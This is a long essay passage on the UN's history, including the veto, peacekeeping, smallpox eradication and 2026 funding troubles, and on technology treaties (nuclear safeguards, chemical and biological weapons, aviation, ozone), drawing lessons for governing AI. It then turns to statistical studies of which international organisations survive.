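Governments have amended the Charter only to enlarge two of the UN's councils and adjust the related voting numbers. They have made larger changes by reinterpreting the text or working around it.

The Korean War prompted an early change in how the United Nations responds to a veto. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council because the Nationalist government, which had lost China's civil war and fled to Taiwan, still held China's seat. In the Soviet delegate's absence, the Council recommended military help for South Korea. He returned in August and blocked further action. In November the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution, which allows it to meet in emergency session and recommend measures, including the use of force, when a veto stops the Council from dealing with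 a threat to peace. Calling the session is a procedural matter, so no permanent member can veto it. But the Assembly can only make recommendations, which members are free to ignore.

In 1956 Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, and Britain and France vetoed the Council's call for a ceasefire. The Assembly met in emergency session, where Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, proposed placing a UN force between the armies. The secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, worked out its rules within days. The soldiers would come from countries not involved in the conflict, enter with Egypt's consent and shoot only in self-defence. American pressure on the pound probably did more than any vote to make Britain stop, but the force gave the invaders a way to leave without simply conceding defeat.

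The Charter doesn't mention this kind of peacekeeping. Hammarskjöld reportedly joked that it belonged in "Chapter six and a half", between the chapters on peaceful settlement and on force. The UN has used the method ever since, and most statistical studies find that it reduces violence. But it depends on consent. Egypt told the force to leave in May 1967, and war with Israel followed in June.

The Chinese seat was a harder problem, because for two decades the government that ruled almost all of China was not represented in the UN. In October 1971 the Assembly voted by 76 to 35 to recognise the People's Republic as China's only lawful representative and to expel the Nationalists. It treated this as a question of who represented an existing member, so the Charter did not need amending. Article 23 still names the "Republic of China" and the Soviet Union as permanent members, although Russia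 took over the Soviet seat by letter in 1991.

Specialised agencies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Labour Organization do much of the UN's work. Each has its own treaty, members and budget, and no state has a veto, so they could keep working through the Cold War while the Security Council was deadlocked.

Indonesia is the only state that has ever left the UN. It left in January 1965 because Malaysia, whose existence President Sukarno opposed, had taken a seat on the Security Council. Sukarno planned a rival organisation of "new emerging forces" and began building a headquarters for it in Jakarta, but it never opened. In September 1966 Indonesia announced that it would resume cooperation, and the UN let it return without a new application, treating the absence as a pause.

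People cite Indonesia's return to the UN as evidence that universal membership strongly attracts states. An outsider has no vote and little say in the rules that others make, and a rival body is worth little until many states join it. But by 1966 General Suharto had taken power from Sukarno and wanted Western loans and an end to the conflict with Malaysia. He would probably have returned to almost any organisation that his new creditors belonged to. The failure of the rival body is perhaps better evidence, since other governments angry with the UN did not leave to join it.

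### What the veto bought and what it cost

Defenders of the veto argue that it keeps the most powerful states in the UN. The Soviet Union faced hostile majorities in the early UN and cast nearly all the vetoes of the first twenty years. Without a veto, it would have had to obey the majority, defy the organisation openly or leave. Defenders also argue that the veto stops the Council from ordering force against a nuclear power, which could turn a regional war into a world war.

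Critics point to the wars on which the Council could not act. In 1956 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Hungary. On 25 February 2022, the day after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a demand that it withdraw, while its ambassador was chairing the Council. Eleven of the fifteen members had voted in favour. The General Assembly then condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but the war continued. The permanent members also use the veto to protect their allies, as the United States did when it repeatedly vetoed resolutions demanding a ceasefire in Gaza. The number of vetoes understates their effect, because diplomats often drop a proposal when they know it will fail.

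The Council has also failed when no member used its veto. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, its members voted unanimously to cut the UN force there to 270 people. No government with a capable army wanted to send troops.

The veto's defenders may also overstate how much it explains the UN's long life. Under the League's unanimity rule the great powers could already block most decisions, yet Japan, Germany and Italy left anyway. Japan left over a condemnation with no penalty attached, while the Soviet Union and later Russia stayed in the UN through similar condemnations. The difference may lie in what these governments wanted. The three that left the League were trying to overturn the settlement of 1919, whereas the UN's five permanent members had won the war in 1945 and held the most privileged positions in the new order. The veto was very probably a condition of American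 and Soviet entry, since both governments insisted on it, but it is less clear that it kept them in the UN.

The United States and China, the leading AI powers, can each veto Security Council resolutions, so the Council cannot impose AI rules on either without its consent. But if the permanent members agreed, the Council could order every state to pass laws on dangerous AI models, as it did in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists. Other governments might well resent such an order from powers that can veto any action against themselves. The General Assembly created the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue on AI, and neither can make binding rules.

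### Smallpox

The eradication of smallpox is the UN system's strongest achievement, and the two superpowers worked on it together. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that WHO eradicate the disease. The Soviet Union had only recently returned to WHO after walking out in 1949. WHO's members agreed to the proposal the next year but gave the campaign little money, because WHO was already spending heavily on trying to eradicate malaria. In 1966 they narrowly approved about $2.4 million a year for an intensified effort starting in 1967. Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, ran it. He later recalled that WHO's director-general expected the campaign to fail and wanted an American in charge to take the blame.

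Fenner, Henderson and colleagues estimated in the official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (1988), that 10 to 15 million people caught smallpox in 1967 and about 2 million died. The last person to catch it naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and recovered. A laboratory leak in Birmingham killed one woman in 1978. WHO declared the world free of smallpox in May 1980.

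The campaign cost roughly 300 million dollars, and the affected countries paid about two-thirds of it. The Soviet Union gave more than 1.4 billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which survived tropical heat. The United States provided money and specialists and led the work in West and Central Africa. A cheap forked needle let each batch of vaccine vaccinate about four times as many people.

The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in every country affected by smallpox. In Nigeria in late 1966, a team led by the American doctor William Foege had too little vaccine for that. The team radioed missionaries to ask where they had seen cases, then vaccinated the people around each one, and the outbreak died out. This became the main method. In India, where about 188,000 people caught smallpox in 1974, health workers went from house to house with a picture of the rash, sealed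 off infected households and vaccinated their neighbours. India had its last case the following year. Some teams in South Asia vaccinated people by force.

The disease itself made this possible. Smallpox lived only in humans, so it could not return from an animal host. Nearly everyone who could pass it on had a visible rash, and it spread slowly enough for vaccinators to get ahead of it. One dose of vaccine gave protection for years and left a scar that an inspector could check. Malaria had none of these advantages. Mosquitoes carry it, people can have it without symptoms, and there was no vaccine. In 1969 WHO abandoned its goal of eradicating malaria worldwide, although that campaign had far more money than the smallpox campaign.

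WHO shares the credit for eradicating smallpox with national governments and local health workers. Europe and North America had eliminated the disease through national programmes, and some other countries would surely have followed. Local health workers did most of the labour, while WHO seldom had more than about 150 international staff on the campaign. But no country could safely stop vaccinating while the virus survived elsewhere, because one unvaccinated region could reinfect its neighbours. WHO shared vaccine, compared countries' reports and sent help to the last few places with smallpox, and it is hard to see who else could have done that in both Soviet and American allies.

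Eradicating smallpox also didn't require the superpowers to give up anything they valued. The United States was spending well over a hundred million dollars a year to protect its people from a disease it no longer had, so eradication soon paid for itself. Cooperation stopped where the virus had military value. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviet Union had secretly stockpiled smallpox by the ton. Frontier AI is more like smallpox as a weapon than as a disease, because governments and companies want what it can do.

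### Money and leadership in 2026

The United States has now withdrawn from WHO and from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and it paid the UN nothing in 2025, according to The Pioneer's *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026). Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), citing a Congressional Research Service study, reports that the country is leaving more than thirty UN bodies. It remains a member of the UN itself. Earlier American departures from UN agencies were temporary. The United States left the International Labour Organization in 1977 and rejoined in 1980, and it had left and rejoined UNESCO twice before its latest withdrawal.

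Unpaid dues are the more immediate danger. The UN's regular budget for 2026 is 3.45 billion dollars, of which the United States must pay 22% and China 20%. The United States paid 160 million dollars in February, then 725 million towards the regular budget and 102 million for peacekeeping in September. At the end of September it still owed 4.26 billion, most of it for peacekeeping. Part of that debt stems from a cap Congress set in 1994, which limits the American share of peacekeeping costs to 25%, less than the UN charges.

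Most other members pay. By 30 September, 141 states had paid their regular dues in full, five more than a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). India's delegate said one member owed over 90% of the regular-budget arrears. Two members owed about 88% of the 4.1 billion dollars in unpaid peacekeeping contributions. The UN's finances are therefore weak mainly because they depend heavily on a few governments.

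An old accounting rule made matters worse by requiring the UN to credit unspent money to its members at the end of each budget period, even if the money was unspent because they had never paid it. In June 2026 the Assembly suspended this rule for a four-year trial. The UN's controller said in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) that without the change, the UN would have had to return 420 million dollars from its regular budget in January 2027. He compared the reform to getting a damaged boat to the coast for repair.

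The secretary-general, António Guterres, responded to the shortage with UN80, a programme of cuts and reorganisation named after the UN's eightieth anniversary. In October 2025 he proposed cutting spending by 15% and posts by 19%, according to a United Nations press release. Members approved a budget about 7% below the previous year's. A year later he reported that the secretariat had lost 3,116 posts, and he proposed moving more jobs to cheaper cities, especially Nairobi, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says*.

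American officials see such cuts as overdue. A State Department spokesman told the Indian news agency IANS that Washington wanted the UN to do less and do it better (*US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts*, Prokerala, 2026). Withholding money seems to have given the United States influence, since the UN made its fastest cuts in decades. But *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that a smaller budget does not help if members fail to pay that too. Withholding money also works only for a state whose share is large enough for the UN to miss.

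Article 19 should discourage members from withholding dues, but it has never worked against a great power. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping missions it opposed, and by 1964 it owed enough to lose its vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly feared that the Soviets would walk out, so it avoided voting for almost an entire session. In 1965 the United States stopped demanding enforcement and announced that it reserved the same right not to pay. At current rates the American share of the regular and peacekeeping budgets is about 2.1 billion dollars a year, so a debt of 4.26 billion is roughly two years' dues, close to the limit for losing its vote. Even if the Assembly enforced the rule this time, the United States would keep its veto in the Security Council.

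The same veto has held up the choice of the next secretary-general. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. The Council recommends a successor to the Assembly, which makes the appointment and has never rejected the Council's choice. The National's *UAE's Nusseibeh makes gains in race to become next UN leader* (2026) reports that the Council held its tenth informal poll on 30 November, equalling the record number set in 1996. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had eleven votes in favour and four against, two of them from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight in favour, one short of the nine required, and one permanent member voted against her.

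The American ambassador said that the Council might have to consider a caretaker Secretary-General. *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* (Massoud, 2026) explains that the Charter contains no procedure for this. By early December the Council had not chosen anyone, and Liberia's ambassador, its chair that month, had set no date for another poll, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Seeks Breakthrough On Next UN Secretary General*. Two diplomats quoted in The Straits Times' *Ecuador’s Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground* still expected a decision before the end of the year and thought Nusseibeh was close to being chosen.

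A former UN official warned in Fakti.bg's *The UN Still Has No Successor to Guterres* that without a secretary-general, the Security Council and General Assembly could keep meeting, but senior appointments and the budget would run into difficulty. The UN has been through long deadlocks over the post before. In 1981 China blocked a third term for Kurt Waldheim through sixteen ballots. The only real vacancy came in 1961, when Dag Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash. The Soviet Union was then demanding that three people replace the secretary-general, each able to block the others. About six weeks after the crash, it accepted U Thant of Burma as acting secretary-general, and he stayed for ten years.

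## Agencies and treaties built around one technology

The UN Charter covers any threat to peace, so the Security Council has to deal with whatever disputes arise among its members. Governments have also built institutions that each cover a single technology, and many proposals for an international AI body copy one of these. The best known deal with nuclear material, chemical weapons, biological weapons, civil aviation and the gases that destroy the ozone layer. They differ widely in how members check on one another and in what a member risks by cheating.

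### The Baruch Plan

In late 1945 many Americans, inside and outside government, expected atomic bombs to wipe out cities in any future major war. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company, looked for a way to prevent this. Its report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write, assumed that inspectors alone could not do so and proposed the international monopoly on dangerous nuclear work that became the core of the Baruch Plan. The body in charge would spread its plants across many countries, so that no state would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed. Countries would receive "denatured" fuel for their power stations. The planners hoped this fuel would be useless for bombs, but no such fuel exists.

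President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a plan to the UN, largely because Congress liked him. Baruch made the proposal harsher. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no great power could veto it. A survey of Soviet uranium would come early, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

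Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied within days with the opposite sequence. Under his proposal, all states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

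Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons faced too many obstacles for better diplomacy to save it. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and many American officials thought their monopoly was useful and would last for years. Inspection was a deeper problem, because any system thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to strike in the Soviet Union. The plan might have survived only if circumstances had been very different, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been roughly equal in military strength.

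Zaidi and Dafoe had much less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side of the Baruch Plan than for the American side. They also advise readers to study how officials reasoned along the way and not to draw much from the outcome, because it is a single case. By that reasoning, the plan is better evidence about the order in which rivals give things up than about whether international control can ever work.

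### How nuclear safeguards work

Governments created a far more modest institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, and it began work in 1957 with two tasks, to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made those checks compulsory for most of the world. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, and the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

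Safeguards resemble a financial audit. The operator of a plant measures its nuclear material, and the government sends the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors then count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and take samples, and they leave cameras and seals to monitor the material between visits. At the end of each period they take the opening stock, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what is left. The result should be zero but seldom is, because measurements contain errors.

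Inspectors therefore need to know how large a loss matters. The IAEA measures losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, the IAEA counts uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. It makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in material enriched to 20% or more, and 75 kg in material enriched to less than that. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month if the material is almost ready for a weapon, and within a year if it would need much more processing.

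If a large plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if none was stolen. The IAEA relies heavily on cameras and continuous monitoring at such plants, as well as on the accounts.

An audit of declared material can also miss a secret programme. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and passed its inspections throughout the 1980s while trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors regularly visited. The programme was discovered only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council gave inspectors sweeping powers in the country.

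In response, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must declare much more, including their uranium mines and their manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations at a day's notice and wipe surfaces with cloths that pick up microscopic traces of uranium. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force. But the protocol is optional, and a government with something to hide has good reason to refuse it.

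President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever built them, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND. Vermeer counts this as a clear success for efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons, although he thinks Eisenhower's policy of sharing nuclear technology probably sped up their spread at first. Safeguards were only partly responsible for the success, because American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also reduced those countries' need for their own bombs.

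### Iran and the limits of enforcement

The IAEA cannot punish anyone. Its 35-member board can only report a state to the Security Council, where the veto applies.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in Iran in 2002. Inspectors followed up and found violations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and intrusive monitoring in exchange for the lifting of sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, even though the monitoring was working and the IAEA was still confirming that Iran was complying. Iran began to break the limits as American sanctions tightened.

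On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The IAEA's statute obliges the board to report such a breach to the Security Council. The board delayed the report to give Iran time to change course, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026). It voted to report Iran in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against it, so the Council is unlikely to act.

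IAEA inspectors used to visit Iranian facilities almost daily. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that they have not entered any of the bombed sites since the strikes of June 2025, and that in the quarter before November 2026 they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that Iran has kept them out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it declared in 2025. The inspectors cannot verify the whereabouts of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities.

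Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that members of parliament have drafted bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and are waiting for a decision by the country's leaders. Iran may well have its own reasons for hiding its uranium, but the Soviet Union had the same fear about inspection in 1946, and other governments will have noticed what happened to Iran. The United States and Israel acted outside the IAEA when they used force, and the agency lost its access as a result.

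### Chemical weapons

The 1925 treaty that banned the use of poison gas in war still let governments make and store it. Iraq used gas against Iranian troops in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurds with it in Halabja in 1988. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans possession as well as use. Its 193 members must declare their stocks and destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a body modelled on the IAEA.

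By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared. Not all of that was because of the treaty, since Congress had ordered the destruction of most American stocks in 1985. But the treaty assured each country that others were destroying their stocks too.

OPCW inspectors also visit ordinary chemical factories, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can demand a challenge inspection of any site with as little as twelve hours' notice. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours, so a few allies of the accused state cannot block it.

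No member has ever asked for a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal secret intelligence, might face an inspection in return, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. Some defenders of the system reply that the threat of an inspection deters cheating by itself. That is possible, but the threat may also have lost its force because nobody has ever carried it out.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after an attack with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Under a US-Russian agreement, the OPCW supervised the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But Syria had not declared everything, and its forces kept using chemical weapons. A joint UN and OPCW team blamed the government for a sarin attack in 2017, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

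The OPCW's members found a partial way around the veto. In 2018 they voted to let the organisation identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step brought anyone to trial, and inspectors gained much better access only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024. Still, Syria gave up a large part of its arsenal during a civil war, which it is unlikely to have done without the threat of air strikes. Inspectors made that threat useful by giving Syria a way to comply that others could check.

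### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Since 1987, members have been expected to send annual reports on their laboratories and on disease outbreaks. When Wasil and colleagues wrote, a unit of three people supported this work. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by signing.

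The Soviet Union signed too, and in 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. They learned the programme's real size from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

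Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. Wasil and colleagues say it did so because cheats could still have hidden their work in undeclared facilities and because inspections might have exposed companies' secrets. American officials did make both complaints. Addressing the first would have required more intrusive inspections and addressing the second less intrusive ones, so it is hard to see what system would have satisfied the officials.

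Wasil and colleagues conclude from the contrast between the chemical and biological weapons treaties that verification is essential. The comparison is useful because the weapons are similar and largely the same governments joined both treaties. But biological weapons are harder to inspect. A chemical arsenal consists of tonnes of material and the plants that make it, while a biological programme can destroy its cultures within hours and regrow them later from a small sample. The treaties also come from different periods, since governments completed only the chemical one after the Cold War.

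Inspectors have not caught every chemical weapons programme. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a nerve agent developed by Soviet scientists. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. The chemical weapons treaty has a much better record than the biological weapons treaty on large stockpiles, but not a clearly better one on small secret stockpiles.

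### Civil aviation

Bombing raids had made people afraid of aircraft long before 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the efforts to put aviation under international control the next-best parallel to the Baruch Plan. In November 1944, delegates from more than fifty countries met in Chicago to settle the rules for peacetime flying. Australia and New Zealand wanted an international body to own and run the airlines on the main routes. Britain wanted one to allocate routes and flights. The United States, which had most of the world's transport planes, wanted open competition.

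The governments that negotiated the Chicago Convention could not agree on commercial questions, so they left those out of the treaty. The convention confirmed that each state controls its own airspace, so airlines needed permission to fly scheduled services into another country. Governments then traded these rights in pairs, starting with an agreement between Britain and the United States in 1946. The convention also created ICAO to write technical standards on matters such as pilots' licences, radio procedures and airworthiness. ICAO's council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, and any country that cannot meet a standard must tell the others.

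States have a strong reason to meet ICAO's standards, because other countries can otherwise refuse to recognise their pilots' licences and aircraft certificates. Since 1999 ICAO has audited whether governments supervise their airlines properly. In 2015 its auditors found serious failings in Thailand. ICAO supplied the information, but the penalties came from other governments and lost business. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand rebuilt its regulator, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

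Aviation is also unusual in separating the study of mistakes from punishment. In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier and told their own company, but the warning did not reach other airlines. In 1976 the United States opened a confidential reporting system run by the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. ICAO's rules likewise require accident investigators to look for causes and leave questions of blame to others.

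Flying has become far safer. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a colleague calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, radar and training explain much of the improvement, and airlines would have wanted safe aircraft anyway, since passengers avoid companies whose planes crash. ICAO's contribution is therefore very hard to isolate.

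The system works less well when a government breaks the rules on purpose. In May 2021 Belarus used a false bomb threat to make a passenger jet land in Minsk, where police arrested a dissident journalist. The European Union closed its airspace to Belarusian airlines within weeks, but ICAO's council didn't condemn Belarus until more than a year later.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

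The first version of the Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. But it let members tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, without new ratification. Members used this power in 1990 to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and again in 1992 to bring the date for rich countries forward to 1996.

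Other provisions encouraged countries to join. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the agreement, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid the added cost of switching to substitutes. China and India joined only after rich countries had agreed to the fund. Every UN member had joined by 2009.

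The Montreal Protocol has no inspectorate. Governments report how much of the controlled gases they produce, import and export, and scientists independently measure those gases in the air. In 2018 researchers noticed that the decline of one gas, CFC-11, had slowed in a way that only new emissions could explain, although reported production was close to zero. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced around half of the increase in emissions to eastern China, where factories had been using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. China cracked down, and within a few years global emissions had fallen back.

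Under the Montreal Protocol, a government that misses its targets usually receives help before it faces any penalty. Russia could not meet the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs after the Soviet economy collapsed. Other members accepted a new timetable, and foreign donors paid to close Russia's CFC plants, which stopped production in 2000.

Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals it controls. UN scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. A NASA-led team estimated in 2009 that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 if CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. That assumption exaggerates the protocol's effect, since governments would surely have reacted at some point. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and several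 countries made early cuts larger than the protocol required. Even so, China and India would very likely have switched more slowly without the protocol's financial aid and the threat of trade restrictions.

The costs were also low. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes.

### Comparing the cases

Two studies have looked for lessons about AI in cases like these. In one, Wasil and colleagues compared the IAEA, the chemical and biological treaties, the START nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. They asked what each was for, what powers it had, who made its decisions and what happened when a member broke the rules. They found that most agreements balance openness against secrecy, give technically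 advanced countries extra influence, and reward members with benefits such as help with peaceful uses of chemistry. They also warned that enforcement often depends on outside bodies that can deadlock.

Good verification is not enough to sustain an agreement. Under the START treaties, the United States and Russia could count warheads and missiles at each other's bases. Russia nevertheless halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The last of the treaties expired in February 2026. The Wassenaar Arrangement requires consensus for every decision, so Russia has been able to block updates to the lists of controlled goods, and the other members cannot expel it.

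Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He picked them because they differ from one another and influential people were already proposing to copy their rules for AI. He argues that governance works better where people agree on norms, there are physical things to control, and governments and companies cooperate. He suggests that a nuclear-style regime might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. Looser rules like the internet's might suit low-risk AI, while AI that is dangerous but widely accessible might need rules closer to those for genetic engineering.

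The table sets out the conditions in the five cases described above.

| Condition | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Aviation | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early sign of danger | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Gas attacks in war | Wartime use, little known to the public | Bombing raids and crashes | Antarctic ozone hole |
| Something outsiders can measure | Uranium and plutonium | Stockpiles and factories | Very little | Regulators' work and accident rates | Gases in the air |
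| Formal checks | Inspections | Inspections | None | Audits of governments | National reports |
| Reward for members | Peaceful nuclear technology | Trade in certain chemicals, technical help | Promise of scientific exchange | Access to foreign airports | Money and trade |
| Sacrifice by the strongest states | Small, as five keep their bombs | Moderate | Small for the United States, large for the Soviet Union | Small | Small once substitutes existed |
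| Main pressure on cheats | Security Council, subject to veto | Loss of voting rights; Security Council | Security Council, subject to veto | Other states' flight bans | Loss of funding and trade |

The aviation and ozone agreements have the best records. Under both, a member that broke the rules stood to lose business without a Security Council vote. Both also required little of the strongest states and produced results that outsiders could measure. Five cases are too few to show which of these advantages mattered most, because at least six conditions are involved. The cases are also not independent, since the designers of the OPCW copied the IAEA.

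A small set of cases can still show how an institution fails. For example, inspectors who checked only declared material missed Iraq's hidden programme. But the cases are not enough to estimate how often such institutions succeed, because neither Wasil and colleagues nor Vermeer drew a random sample or looked for technologies that governments tried and failed to bring under common rules.

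## Statistical studies of which international organisations survive

Political scientists have listed the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815, including many that are now almost forgotten, and checked which still exist. The two main studies both found that many no longer exist, but they differ on what helped the others survive.

### How to measure survival

Survival analysis, a method best known from medical research, can estimate how long organisations last without requiring researchers to guess when those still running will end. It counts every year in which an organisation could have ended, so one still running contributes all its years so far. A simple average of the ages at which organisations ended would be misleading. In the largest dataset that average is 23 years, but it leaves out every organisation still running, and some of those are more than a century old.

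The hazard is the risk that a surviving organisation will die in the coming year. If the hazard is always 1%, the chance of lasting 50 years is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. If the hazard is half as large, the chance is about 78%. A hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by another's, in this case 0.5. The ratio alone is not enough to predict how long an organisation will last, because halving a tiny risk changes very little.

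Both studies use a Cox model, which estimates hazard ratios for several features at once. Whenever an organisation dies, the model compares it with those that survived past the same age. The results are correlations, and they can mislead if an unmeasured factor affects both a feature and survival.

### Members, subject and age

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, found that 218 (39%) of the 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 had died by 2015. About half of those deaths came within twenty years of founding. She counted an organisation as dead if governments dissolved it, merged it into another body, let its treaty expire or replaced it with something substantially different, or if it had been inactive for ten years.

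Organisations with more members died less often. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's model, each extra member is associated with about a 3% lower hazard of death, and twenty extra members with roughly half the hazard. However, she used the number of members at death or, for living organisations, in 2015. Fourteen organisations that survived both world wars and still exist had 18 members on average in 1914 and 125 in 2015. They gained most of those members because they had survived, so the model probably overestimates how much membership protects an organisation. She herself warns that successful organisations attract members.

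Her separate analysis of the First World War avoids this problem because it uses membership in 1914. Of the 47 organisations that existed when the war began, she counts 16 as casualties of the war. The survivors had 14 members on average, compared with 7 for the casualties. The casualties included 4 of the 25 worldwide organisations and 9 of the 12 European ones.

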